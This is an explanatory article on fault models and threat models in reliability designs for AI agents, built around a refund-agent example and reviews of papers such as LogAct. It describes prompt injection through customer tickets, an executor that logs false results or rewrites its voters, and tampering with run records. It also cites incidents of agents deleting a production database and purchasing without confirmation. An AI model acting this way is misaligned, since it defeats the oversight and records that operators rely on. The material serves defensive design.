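# Operational and adversarial faults in reliability architectures for AI agents

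## Faults, attackers and the parts of an agent system

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, to choose each action and ordinary software to carry it out. Agents fail as other software does, for example when a server crashes, a reply goes missing or the same request goes out twice. Unlike other software, they can also fail because the model chooses the wrong action. A reliability architecture is the arrangement of logs, retries, checks and repairs that keeps an agent usable despite these failures. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) argues that reliability depends mainly on this arrangement, and that even a very good model behaves inconsistently without it.

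Nowaczyk counts resistance to manipulation as part of reliability. Many designs are narrower and assume that nobody is trying to make the agent fail. Faults fall into two classes according to whether that assumption holds. An *operational fault*, such as a crash, timeout, duplicated call or model error, has no malicious aim behind it. An *adversarial fault* is one that someone causes or exploits to do harm or gain an advantage. The two can have identical symptoms. For example, a log entry may be missing because a disk filled up or because an employee deleted it, and a design that handles full disks well may offer no protection against deliberate deletion.

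### An agent refunds 80 euros

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle complaints. A customer reports in a ticket that one item in order 4417 arrived broken. The agent reads the ticket, checks the order in the shop's database and calls a payment service to refund 80 euros.

The model receives and returns text. Some of the text it returns is a structured request to use a *tool*, here either the order lookup or the payment call. The *harness* is the software that acts on these requests, so the model never accesses the database or moves money directly. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop.

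The harness usually also writes the *run record*, the stored account of what the agent received, decided and did. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes such a record for the company's hosted agents: an append-only log (new entries go at the end and old ones stay as they are) of every model call, tool call and result, from which an operator can reconstruct a whole run. For the refund, four records are enough:

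1. The request: the customer's ticket about order 4417.
2. The decision: refund 80 euros.
3. The payment call: the exact instruction to the payment service.
4. The result: the payment service's reply.

Record 4 is a reply about a refund and doesn't establish that 80 euros arrived in the customer's account. Anthropic's definitions for testing agents make the same distinction. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an engineering example in which an agent saves a design file and the log shows success, but the channel it was supposed to widen is still 1.5 mm across.

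### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

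Suppose the harness has a routine for partial refunds, and its developer forgot to convert cents into euros. The missing conversion is a fault, and it stays *dormant* as long as every refund covers a full order, which could be months. When the ticket about order 4417 requires a partial refund, the routine runs and puts 8,000 in memory where 80 should be. The fault is now *active* and has caused an error, but the service has not yet failed. A spending limit may still stop the call before the customer notices anything. The service fails if the call goes through and the payment service sends out 8,000 euros.

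The chain continues from one component to the next, because one component's failure is a fault for any component that depends on it. If the payment service stops answering, that is a failure of the service and an external fault for the harness. The definition includes "adjudged or hypothesized" because each cause has earlier causes, and an investigator has to decide where to stop tracing them.

An external fault can usually harm a system only if an internal fault enables it to. Avizienis and colleagues call such an internal fault a *vulnerability*, and they equate an attack with a malicious external fault. A harness has a vulnerability if it pastes the customer's ticket into the same block of text as the shop's instructions without marking where one ends and the other begins. A ticket that contains the sentence "shop policy for this order is a refund of 800 euros" is an attack on that vulnerability.

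Components also differ in how they fail. In a *crash fault*, a component stops and sends nothing further. In a *value fault*, it returns a wrong answer. The hardest case is a *Byzantine fault*, in which a component behaves arbitrarily and may send conflicting information to different parties.

### Why objective and intent are separate questions

The 2004 taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints with two values each, such as hardware or software, and permanent or transient. That would give 256 combinations, of which Avizienis and colleagues consider 31 likely. The viewpoints *objective* and *intent* are easy to confuse. Objective is whether someone meant to cause harm, while intent is whether someone meant to do what turned out to be the fault. Three of the four possible combinations of these two viewpoints occur.

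The taxonomy calls a fault a mistake if it is neither malicious nor deliberate. The missing conversion from cents is a mistake because the developer was unaware of it.

A fault can also be deliberate but non-malicious, which the taxonomy calls a bad decision. Suppose the shop's engineers find that writing record 3 to disk before each payment slows the agent down, so they switch that step off for the holiday season. They do this knowingly and mean no harm. A week later the harness crashes in the middle of a refund, and nobody can tell whether the money went out. Avizienis and colleagues trace most deliberate development faults to trade-offs like this, over performance, ease of use or money, and observe that people often recognise the decision as a fault only after the failure. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) also classifies design defects caused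 by cost constraints as non-malicious.

The third combination is malicious and deliberate, as when the customer plants the false policy in the ticket, or when an employee adds code that sends every hundredth refund to a private account. The fourth, a malicious fault that nobody intended, is close to a contradiction. The 2004 paper excludes it by treating the question of intent as inapplicable to malicious faults. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, also excludes this combination, because it lists malicious faults only under "deliberate".

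Classifying faults by intent alone would put the holiday-season shortcut and the employee's theft in the same category, but they need quite different defences. An ordinary design review could have caught the shortcut, and the engineers will explain what they switched off if asked. The employee will study the review process and write the code so that it passes.

One failure can involve both an honest mistake and a malicious attack. In an example from Avizienis and colleagues, an attacker runs a script against a program whose developers mistakenly left out a check on the size of its input. An engineer who adds the missing check corrects the mistake and also prevents this attack.

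The 2004 taxonomy uses "operational fault" more broadly than the sense defined at the start, which excludes malice. In the taxonomy, the term covers any fault that occurs while the system is in use rather than during development, including viruses and break-ins. The smart grid paper even defines an intrusion as an "intentional operational fault", which would be a contradiction in the sense defined at the start.

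### Fault models and threat models

No design tolerates every fault, so engineers have to write down which ones they expect. A *fault model* lists the ways a design assumes its components can fail. The refund agent's fault model might contain the following assumptions. The harness may crash at any moment and restart. The payment service may be slow, or may pay but fail to deliver the reply. The model may pick the wrong order or the wrong amount. The disk keeps every write it has confirmed.

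The last item belongs in the model as much as the others do, because it marks a failure that the design will not survive. Avizienis and colleagues treat the gap between assumed and actual faults as a limit on fault tolerance in its own right. They say it can arise when a component fails in a way not on the list, or when several components fail together although the designers assumed they would fail independently. Assuming that every component can fail in the worst way requires more redundancy and more complicated machinery, and Avizienis and colleagues warn that the resulting system can be less dependable overall.

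A *threat model* is a list of attackers, with their powers and aims. The refund agent's first attacker is a customer who can put any text into a ticket, wants money that the shop does not owe, and has no access to the shop's machines or keys. The second is an employee who can edit the run record and wants to hide a refund to a friend. Because their powers and aims are so different, a design can stop the customer without stopping the employee.

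Wang and colleagues list both non-malicious faults and adversary capabilities for agents that operate engineering software. The non-malicious faults include planning omissions, mistaken units, duplicate jobs, tools that do nothing and invalid checkpoints. The adversary can induce unauthorised actions through prompts or outside content, swap parameters after the system has approved a call, and fabricate a tool's report of success. Wang and colleagues assume the adversary cannot compromise the organisation's identity system, alter protected clocks, or bypass all the adapters (the software that connects the agent to its tools) and change the databases directly. These exclusions are probably the most useful part for a buyer. For example, the model does not cover an attacker with a database administrator's password, which Wang and colleagues leave to lower-level protection.

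Fault models and threat models differ in form because faults and attackers behave differently. Engineers can often attach a rate to a hardware fault, but Avizienis and colleagues noted in 2004 that the evaluation of deliberate attacks lacked an accepted basis in probability. A fault model may therefore list how often faults occur, while a threat model lists what an attacker can do. The smart grid paper describes non-malicious faults as infrequent and random, which is roughly right for worn-out hardware but wrong for many software faults. The cents routine, for example, fails on every partial refund. Still, none of these accidental faults is timed to do the most damage.

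Under the fault model above, record 4 is missing from the log because the harness crashed between the call and the reply. The sensible repair is to read record 3, query the payment service for the outcome and fill in the gap. Under the threat model, the employee deleted record 4 and may also have changed the amount in record 3, in which case the same repair would start from a forged instruction.

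### The usual reliability mechanisms

The most basic protection is a *durable log* that the harness writes before it acts. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built an add-on for agent frameworks that keeps such a log. It intercepts each tool call and logs it as "pending" before running the tool, then changes the status to "completed" or "failed". If the shop's harness crashes mid-refund, the engineers can see where it stopped because the log contains record 3 but not record 4.

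Where the log is stored affects whether a session can survive a crash. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company first ran the harness, the log and the workspace for the agent's code in a single container (an isolated software environment), and lost the whole session whenever the container failed. The engineers then moved the log outside the container. A new harness can now fetch the log after a crash and resume from the last event, so nothing in the old one has to survive.

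When the harness resumes, it may not know whether the first payment call went through. If it repeats the call, the customer may receive 160 euros, and if it gives up, the customer may receive nothing. The harness can avoid this problem by attaching an *idempotency key* to the call, which is an identifier such as "refund-4417-1". The payment service stores the key with the outcome, and when a second call arrives with the same key, it returns the stored outcome without paying again. The harness has to write the key into record 3 before the first attempt, because the payment service treats a retry with a new key as a second refund. The same happens if the model reconsiders and issues a new request of its own.

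A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's state. The harness can return to it after a fault, so the agent does not have to read the ticket and check the order again. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that returning to a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but does not undo an email, a booking or an update to a remote service. If the agent returns to its state from before the refund, the 80 euros have still been paid, but its working memory has no record of the payment.

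*Compensation* is an action that undoes or offsets an earlier action that the system cannot roll back. The idea comes from *sagas*, a database technique that splits a long transaction into a series of short ones, each with an undo operation. In the standard example, which Perera and colleagues also use, an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, so it has to cancel the flight and hotel. Their system first retries the failed call, then has a language model look for an alternative tool. If both attempts fail, it compensates the completed steps in reverse order. For a mistaken refund of 80 euros, the compensation would be a new charge for the same amount, which the customer may well dispute.

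Some actions have no compensation at all. When the RAC system finds none for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For a payment tool that somebody forgot to register properly, the assumption is false and the money stays out. *Atomix* deals with irreversible actions by holding them back. The confirmation email to the customer would wait in a queue until the rest of the transaction had settled. (Avizienis and colleagues use "compensation" for something else again, the use of redundancy to mask an error, so a reader who moves between the two literatures has to check which one is meant.)

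Mohammadi and colleagues compared these mechanisms by running an agent on simulated retail customer-service tasks and making each tool call fail with a probability of 30 per cent. The injected faults included timeouts, duplicate deliveries and actions that took effect but never returned a reply. A run counted as a clean success only if the final state contained no leftovers, duplicates or unresolved compensations. *Atomix*, which combines several of the mechanisms, succeeded on 17 of 30 tasks, and replay from a checkpoint succeeded on 16, which is not a meaningful difference. Compensation alone and the other methods in that test succeeded on between 0 and 7 per cent of tasks. The 30 per cent fault rate is a stress setting, far from normal operation, and the error bars are wide with only 30 tasks. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on compensation alone. In a separate test of irreversible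 emails, *Atomix* held back all 500 that should not have been sent and released all 500 valid ones.

The last of the usual mechanisms is a *vote*. The shop could run three copies of the agent on the same ticket and pay only if at least two propose the same refund. The vote has to come before the payment call, because if each copy pays first, the shop pays three times. Voting works to the extent that the copies fail independently. Avizienis and colleagues explain that identical copies are good enough against hardware faults, because separate machines rarely break in the same way at the same moment. A reproducible design fault affects every identical copy, so protecting against it requires building the copies differently. Three copies of one language model that read the same misleading ticket are at risk of all making the same error. Wang and colleagues similarly note that two simulation reports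 based on the same faulty input do not count as independent confirmation.

### Hashes and signatures

None of these mechanisms would reveal that someone had edited the run record afterwards. Engineers use two cryptographic tools to detect such edits. A *cryptographic hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the *digest*. The same data always gives the same digest, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest. A shop can compute the digest of record 3 today, compute it again next year and compare the two. This comparison is reliable only if the editor could not change the old digest, because a hash involves no secret and anyone who alters the record can compute a matching digest. (A *hash chain* extends the idea to a sequence of records.) A *digital signature*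 does involve a secret. The signer holds a private key, without which nobody can create the signature, and publishes a matching public key, which anybody can use to check it. If the payment service signs its reply and an employee later changes 80 to 800, the check fails, and the employee cannot produce a new signature without the service's private key. Signatures are therefore the usual starting point for *non-repudiation*, evidence that lets a third party reject a false denial. A valid signature shows that somebody used that key on exactly that data, but not that the data is true. For example, a payment service with a bug can sign "refunded 80 euros" when no money has moved.

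## What reliability designs assume, and why they leave attackers out

Few reliability designs for agents ignore attackers completely. Most assume that some components may misbehave on purpose and that the others never will. This division varies a lot between designs, and readers usually have to find it in a short paragraph of assumptions.

### Measuring agents under random faults

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University proposed twelve metrics for how dependably an agent behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds. They grouped them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and applied them to 15 models on two sets of test tasks. They limited reliability to behaviour under "natural variation and incidental faults" and did not evaluate adversarial attacks.

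Their fault robustness metric is the closest to the retries and fallbacks of a reliability architecture. The agent first runs every task undisturbed, which gives a baseline accuracy $\text{Acc}_0$. It then runs the tasks again while the test software injects faults such as timeouts and error replies, which gives $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$. The score is

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

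An agent that solves 80 per cent of the tasks undisturbed and 72 per cent with faults scores 0.9. The cap at 1 applies when an agent happens to do better on the faulty run. Because the score is a ratio, a weak agent can score well, and one that drops from 30 to 29 per cent gets 0.97.

The experimenters injected API, authentication and tool-calling faults with a fixed probability of 0.2, and most models scored close to the maximum. Scores varied much more when the experimenters reworded the instructions without changing the meaning.

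If the refund agent scored close to 1, the shop would know that it copes with a payment service that often times out, but not how it handles a customer who writes tickets to extract money. Rabanser and colleagues partly cover this case, because one of the safety rules they check on customer-service tasks is that the agent resists attempts to get around company policy, as a dishonest customer might make. But their 26 test tasks are fixed, so they don't test the agent against a customer who keeps rewriting the ticket until it works.

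### LogAct: an executor that may crash or lie

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a design from Meta that mixes the two classes of fault. LogAct splits the harness into four components that work through a shared append-only log:

1. The *driver* calls the model and appends the action it proposes, as an "intention".
2. One or more *voters* read the intention, check it and append their votes. A voter can be a set of fixed rules or another language model.
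3. The *decider* applies the current voting policy and appends a commit or an abort.
4. The *executor* waits for a commit, carries out the action and appends the result, which the driver feeds back to the model.

In the refund example, the driver would append "refund 80 euros on order 4417", a voter would check the amount against the order's price, the decider would commit, and the executor would call the payment service. Every log entry has a type, and the log's interface controls which components may append each type, so an executor isn't permitted to append a vote.

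Balakrishnan and colleagues assume very little when they consider safety. The user may ask for something dangerous, the model may output anything, and the environment may contain a *prompt injection*, which is text that someone plants where a model will read it in order to steer the model. Voters also make mistakes, so they will eventually approve an unsafe action. The paper considers three cases of what that action might do.

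In the mildest case, the executor changes the environment but not LogAct itself. For example, it issues a refund of 800 euros, and the log correctly records that amount. The paper calls this case common and benign, but notes that very poor voters could still let an agent delete a company's whole production system.

In the next case, the executor changes itself, which can happen because it runs code written by the model. It may then log false information about everything it does, such as recording a payment of 80 euros when 800 left the account. The voters still work correctly on the intentions they see. Comparing the log with the payment service's own records could expose the false entries, and the paper mentions such a comparison as possible in principle.

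In the worst case, the executor rewrites or replaces the voters or the decider, and every later action passes. LogAct defends against this by running the executor on separate infrastructure under a separate identity, so that it cannot reach the other components or append votes in their name.

For recovery, Balakrishnan and colleagues assume crash faults for all four components, having dealt separately with an executor that gives false reports. The driver, voters and decider are easy to restore because each can load a saved snapshot and replay the log from there. Two deciders can run at the same time, since both reach the same decision and the executor ignores the duplicate. Two drivers would issue duplicate intentions, so a new driver first appends a log entry that shuts out the old one.

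After a reboot, the executor cannot recover just by replaying the log, because its actions have already affected the outside world. Instead, it appends a special result to the log, and the driver passes this to the model. The model then proposes steps to inspect and repair the environment, and the voters vote on those steps as they would on any others.

This procedure suits an executor that stops. It is less clear how well it works when an executor falsifies results for an hour and then stops. The false results would be in the log, and whether the model detected them would depend on how carefully it inspected the environment.

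The remaining part is the log, which the paper assumes is durable and highly available, meaning that entries survive a crash and components can read them when they need to. A log can have both of these operational properties even if someone with access to the storage has changed an entry.

### Agent-Native Telemetry: honest producers, hostile storage

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) draws the boundary almost the opposite way. Its system gives agents records about the computer systems they monitor, such as a server changing from "ready" to "degraded". Software on each machine produces the records and signs them in batches, and a collector checks every batch before adding it to a stored ledger.

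He and Yu assume that the producing software and the collector are honest, although their machines may crash and recover. They allow for an attacker who controls the network and the storage and can drop, duplicate, reorder, delay, alter, truncate or withhold data. In their tests, the system detected all 500 hostile changes to stored data. The guarantee does not cover a compromised producer machine, a rogue collector, a stolen signing key, or an application that never passes an event to the producing software.

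This boundary would help the shop against an employee who edits stored records, but not against one who controls the harness, because the harness would then sign a false record and every later check would pass.

The paper also lists five *trusted components*, the ones whose failure or compromise would void the guarantee: the producing software with its key, the collector's verifier, a separate signer that regularly certifies the latest state of the ledger, the verifier that checks records when someone reads them, and the policy on who may define record formats. A buyer can use this list to see what needs the most protection.

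### Lines through the middle of a component

Some designs include one kind of attack in an otherwise operational fault model. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected ten classes of fault into an agent runtime, including crashes, lost replies and tampering with stored evidence. The full runtime detected all 89 known changes, while a version without sealed evidence detected none. The attacker in this experiment cannot reach the host or the secret key, so the result shows that the seal works when nobody has stolen the key.

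*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a control system for coding agents, puts lost output and network trouble in the same list as a worker agent that approves its own work. The system does not defend against a fully compromised host, model provider or operating-system kernel. *Agentao* (2026), which describes another harness, distinguishes malicious actors from unreliable components. It treats the model as an unreliable component that may misunderstand a policy or follow an injected instruction but has no aims of its own.

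In *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, a paper about an agent that moves cryptocurrency, Yin (2026) is unusually explicit about assumptions. Yin treats the user's software as "fallible" but not directly "adversarial", and gives separate fault and threat models.

| Work | May fail without malice | May be hostile | Has to be sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Tools, data formats, wording of instructions | Outside the scope | The test software and its scoring |
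| Balakrishnan and colleagues | All four components, by crashing | User request, model output, environment, executor | The log, and the isolation of voters and decider |
| He and Yu | Machines, by crashing | Network and storage | Producers, collector, keys |
| Xu | Runtime, replies, writes to storage | Edits to stored evidence | The host and the key |
| Yin | Planning, timing, delivery of requests | Text from outside feeds, in part | Executor code, keys, the service that reads the blockchain |

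Designers rarely set out their whole argument for excluding attackers in one place. The argument, pieced together from their papers and general engineering practice, has five premises, some stronger than others.

### Most failures are accidents

People build retries and logs because they have seen calls time out and servers crash. If operational faults cause most failures, it makes sense to deal with those first.

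The limited evidence available points this way. Yin reports on a deployed wallet agent with 108 production write operations and nine classes of safety bug recorded during development and use. In one incident, which needed no attacker, the agent reported that a transfer had failed when it had gone through, and the retry swapped 200 USDT (a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency) a second time. In another, which also needed no attacker, the value "false" arrived as text, and because the programming language treated any non-empty text as true, an unconfirmed call passed as a confirmed one.

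Rabanser and colleagues introduce their paper on accidental unreliability with three public incidents. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Because they chose these examples to illustrate accidental failures, the examples cannot show how common attacks are. Broad statistics on the causes of agent failures do not seem to exist yet.

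Even good statistics would miss some attacks, because an attack is counted only if someone notices a failure and then recognizes it as an attack. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026; a different Zhao from the one behind LoopSkill) separates a failure from the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether a failure occurred, and points out that an oracle can miss failures. When a customer talks the refund agent into paying money that the shop does not owe, the run looks successful by most ordinary measures because the payment succeeds, the ticket closes and the customer is happy.

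Someone must then recognise the cause of the failure. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) divides bad agents into those that make honest errors and those that deceive, and assumes that other agents cannot tell them apart. An engineer reviewing a wrong refund may also struggle to tell error from deception, and may file the refund under "model error".

Suppose the shop notices 95 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of successful attacks. If 100 of each occurred, its incident list would show 95 accidents and 5 attacks, which would seem to strongly support the premise even though the two were equally common. The percentages are invented, but some gap of this kind is likely because attackers try to avoid notice.

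Designers have good reason to build the operational mechanisms first, because the 95 accidents are still real and an agent that pays twice after every timeout is useless even if nobody attacks it. But that reasoning does not support a claim about how often the agent fails overall.

### Accidents have rates and attackers choose

The second premise is the strongest of the five. Engineers can sample operational faults, inject them in tests and estimate how often the system will fail, but attacks have no fixed rate to estimate.

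Zhao gives a formula that makes the reason visible. In the simplest setting, where the software always responds to a given input in the same way and the oracle makes no mistakes, the probability of failure on the next request is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} O(x)\, P_{\text{op}}(x)$$

Here $O(x)$ is 1 if input $x$ leads to a failure and 0 otherwise. $P_{\text{op}}$ is the *operational profile*, the probability of each input in ordinary use. Suppose one odd phrase in a ticket makes the agent refund ten times the right amount, and honest customers write that phrase once in a million tickets. The phrase adds one in a million to the failure probability, so the shop could reasonably ignore it. A customer who has discovered the phrase will put it in every ticket. This changes the profile but not the software, and the probability of failure for those tickets is 1.

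Zhao also recounts a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustrative calculation, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. An engineer guarding against accidents should therefore fix the five-year fault and leave the hundred others alone. This advice can be badly wrong when there is an attacker, because someone who knows how to trigger a 5,000-year fault can do so repeatedly and at will.

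Injected faults have the same limitation. Suppose a harness gives up on a payment after four failed attempts, and each attempt fails independently with probability 0.2, the rate in the Princeton experiments. The harness then gives up on one payment in 625. But an attacker who can block the payment service's replies can make all four attempts fail whenever they choose.

Researchers do publish success rates for attacks, but these rates cover a known list of attacks, and an attacker who has read the list will try something else. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested LogAct on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. Attacks on an older model succeeded 48.2 per cent of the time without a defence and 1.4 per cent with a rule-based voter. The rules came from a language model's analysis of the older model's runs on the same benchmark, so the researchers call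 the result unsurprising. No attack succeeded against a newer model, even without a voter, and they suspect that this model may have been exposed to the benchmark before.

The premise exaggerates how stable operational rates are. Zhao warns that a change in the model, its instructions, its data sources or its users can invalidate an earlier estimate. Yin found that the measured benefit of a safety layer depends heavily on the underlying model. On 60 adversarial test cases, the same rules raised the pass rate by about 74 percentage points with two models, but by only about 3 points with a third, which was already reluctant to act on ambiguous requests.

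The remaining difference is that attackers, unlike honest customers, change their wording because the shop has fixed a bug. Zhao concludes that a security claim needs its own adversarial tests and worst-case reasoning alongside the reliability estimate. The premise is therefore a good reason to leave attackers out when estimating a failure rate, but a much weaker reason to leave them out of the design.

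### Defences against attackers are expensive

The cost argument is most convincing for replication. Classical protocols that tolerate $F$ Byzantine components need $3F+1$ copies, or four copies to survive one bad one. Balakrishnan and colleagues reject this for agents because so many copies cost too much to run and because nobody can say in advance how many might misbehave. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also makes the second point, noting that the number of compromised agents can grow while a system runs, as one agent infects another.

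Other defences add far less overhead. He and Yu report less than one byte of cryptographic data per record, because one signature covers a whole batch. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) measured single-digit microseconds to decide whether an action complies with policy, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model takes to answer. That measurement covered only the core of the policy engine, without a live agent attached.

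LogAct's voters are in between. The rule-based voter raised the average time per task from 6.7 to 10.6 seconds. It also blocked so many legitimate actions that the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 81.4 to 49.5 per cent. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the rules, raised that share to 78.4 per cent. With both voters, the agent took 12.2 seconds per task and used 13 per cent more tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) than the undefended agent. Losing almost 40 per cent of the tasks its agent completes would be a much bigger problem for a shop than waiting an extra four seconds for each one.

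Xu measured a large slowdown, but it is hard to say how much of it security caused. On Linux, a minimal runtime that rejects unauthorised actions carried out 319 operations per second. With durable authorisation and an ordinary log, the rate fell to 163, so about half the speed was lost before any tamper-evident sealing was added. The full runtime, which also includes reservations, idempotency, a check of the outcome after crashes, and sealed evidence, carried out 42. Xu did not time these additions separately. On the Windows machine, the median delay over the simplest version was about 91 milliseconds per action, which a customer waiting for a refund would not notice.

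A design that requires evidence can also stop working when the evidence is unavailable. When Xu injected faults into the writing of evidence, the full runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it does not mark an action complete without a valid record. In Zhao and colleagues' test of LoopSkill, which had a 30-minute limit, an ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20 tasks, while the agent under LoopSkill solved 7 of 19, and none of those 19 runs reached the final acknowledgement that the protocol requires. The team cut the experiment short after seeing interim results and calls it exploratory, so the exact gap deserves little weight, but the lack of any completed LoopSkill run is still hard to dismiss.

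None of these figures include the administrative work of issuing keys, storing them safely, replacing them and deciding who may use them. A small organization may well find this work harder than anything a benchmark can measure.

### One owner runs all the parts

A company that runs every component has no motive to make one deceive another. A single company might run LogAct's driver, voters, decider and executor. In Xu's experiment, the experimenter owned both the service that received the agent's actions and the independent record of what the agent did.

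This assumption is false for the refund agent as soon as it calls the payment service, which belongs to another company. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes a similar situation for agents in general, where one task may have to commit a code upload, a database write and a call to an outside service. Each has different guarantees, and the task is complete only when all of them have been acknowledged.

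Divided ownership causes problems even when every party is honest. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) takes an outside tool's behaviour as given, because saving a request in the harness does not make the receiving service detect duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) shows that a harness can safely resend a request under the same idempotency key until it gets an answer, if the outside service honours the key.

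Without such a service, the harness has to check whether the first attempt worked, and that check can be wrong. One of the simulated tools in that paper is a mail service whose search results lag by 120 seconds. A harness that sends a message, gets no confirmation, and finds nothing when it searches ten seconds later would treat the message as unsent and send it again.

Malice is harder to exclude once other owners are involved. *Agentao* allows for a tool provider that is benign, compromised, misconfigured or malicious. Tallam describes chains in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which calls a tool that calls another agent, perhaps at another company. Even inside the shop, which has one owner, people's interests can differ from the owner's, as with the employee who refunds a friend.

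The designers' best argument for leaving attackers out is that contracts, reputation and the law already discourage a payment company from lying about refunds. Relying on this is reasonable for an established payment company, but less so for a free plugin that somebody installed last week. It is riskiest in a dispute over a missing payment, when the shop and the payment company each gain if the other turns out to be wrong.

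### Security can come later

LogAct provides the best evidence for this premise. In one test, an agent worked through a stream of tasks, a tenth of which contained attacks, and at first every attack succeeded. After 312 seconds the researchers added the rule-based voter, which blocked the attacks but also some useful work. After 655 seconds they added the second voter and recovered the useful work. The agent kept running throughout, which shows that at least a check on proposed actions can be a separate layer.

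This is possible because LogAct already logged every intention and waited for a decision before acting. Other choices are much harder to change once a system is in use.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also added their design to two existing harnesses, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and one used inside Meta. In both, they could separate the voters from the rest, but the driver and the executor stayed together because ordinary harnesses propose and execute actions in a single loop. Only a version written from scratch separated all the parts. As long as the driver and the executor share a process, code that the executor runs may be able to interfere with the driver, which records the agent's intentions.

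*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes an add-on that gives each record a *message authentication code* (MAC), an integrity tag that anyone with a shared secret key can create and check. The add-on can detect a changed record but not a deleted one, because the remaining records still have valid tags. To detect deletions, the designers would have to link the records together, which would mean changing the record format and every program that writes records.

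Old records are also a problem. If the shop starts signing its log today, the signatures can show whether last year's entries are changed after that, but not whether they had already been changed.

Recovery relies on checkpoints and run records that may not be safe to trust. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that restoring a valid checkpoint can invalidate the state that an earlier security decision relied on. For example, if a manager decided at noon to withdraw the refund agent's permission to pay more than 100 euros, restoring a checkpoint from eleven o'clock might bring the permission back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which compares recovery systems for agents, includes one with machine-checked proofs of whether a restore is safe, but notes that this system still depends on a complete record of the run. An attacker who can delete entries from that record could therefore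 get an unsafe restore approved without breaking the proof.

Tallam argues that existing authorisation software does not extend to agents either. It usually evaluates one request at a time, from one caller, with no memory of what happened earlier in the session. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, yet cause harm by doing one after the other. Tallam's remedy keeps the existing policy languages and wraps them in software that tracks the whole session and the chain of delegation. This is still an added layer, but it works only if the harness passes on information that many harnesses currently discard.

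A designer can fairly answer that nobody has to build all the security at the start. It may be enough to leave room for it by keeping the log writer separate from the component that acts, and by choosing a record format that can take a signature later. This takes little work early on, but it still requires the designer to think about attackers from the start, which the premise was supposed to make unnecessary.

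### When the guarantee depends on the exclusion

If a design leaves attackers out but its published claim would still be true during an attack, the exclusion only limits what the claim covers. If an attack would make the claim false, the guarantee depends on the exclusion.

The Princeton metrics pass this test. A fault robustness of 0.95 measures how an agent performs under a particular set of injected faults, and it stays accurate regardless of how many attackers there are. The risk is that people misuse the score. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for putting an agent into production. They also warn that a good score is not sufficient, but a manager who sees only the score may overlook this.

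Yin's main theorem is different. It concerns a session in which the agent shows the user one proposed transfer, $\tau_p$, before acting. If $\text{real}(\sigma)$ stands for the transfers that actually take effect in session $\sigma$, the theorem promises that

$$\text{real}(\sigma) \in \{\varnothing, \{\tau_p\}\}$$

Yin proves that either nothing happens or the transfer that the user saw happens exactly once. The proof assumes that the service through which the wallet reads the blockchain is honest. If a dishonest service hides a transfer that has gone through, an agent following the rules will check for the transfer, find no trace of it and send it again. The transfer then happens twice, which breaks the guarantee. Yin lists this assumption, so readers can decide whether to accept it.

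*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) also states what it excludes. One of its theorems guarantees a faithful record of every decision, even if the agents that propose actions are hostile. The paper leaves the recording of outside signals, such as the official number of a security flaw, to the harness and treats it as out of scope. If the harness enters the wrong number, the theorem still holds, but an auditor will read a faithful record of a decision based on a false input.

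The dependence is harder to see in LogAct. Balakrishnan and colleagues offer the log as an audit trail and as the basis for recovery, and both uses require that nobody has rewritten it. The log is "append-only" through its interface, and the access rules apply to components that use that interface, but an administrator of the underlying database can bypass both. The paper's stated assumptions are durability and availability. It comes closest to stating another when it remarks that LogAct resembles earlier systems in which trusted verifiers check untrusted programs through a trusted log.

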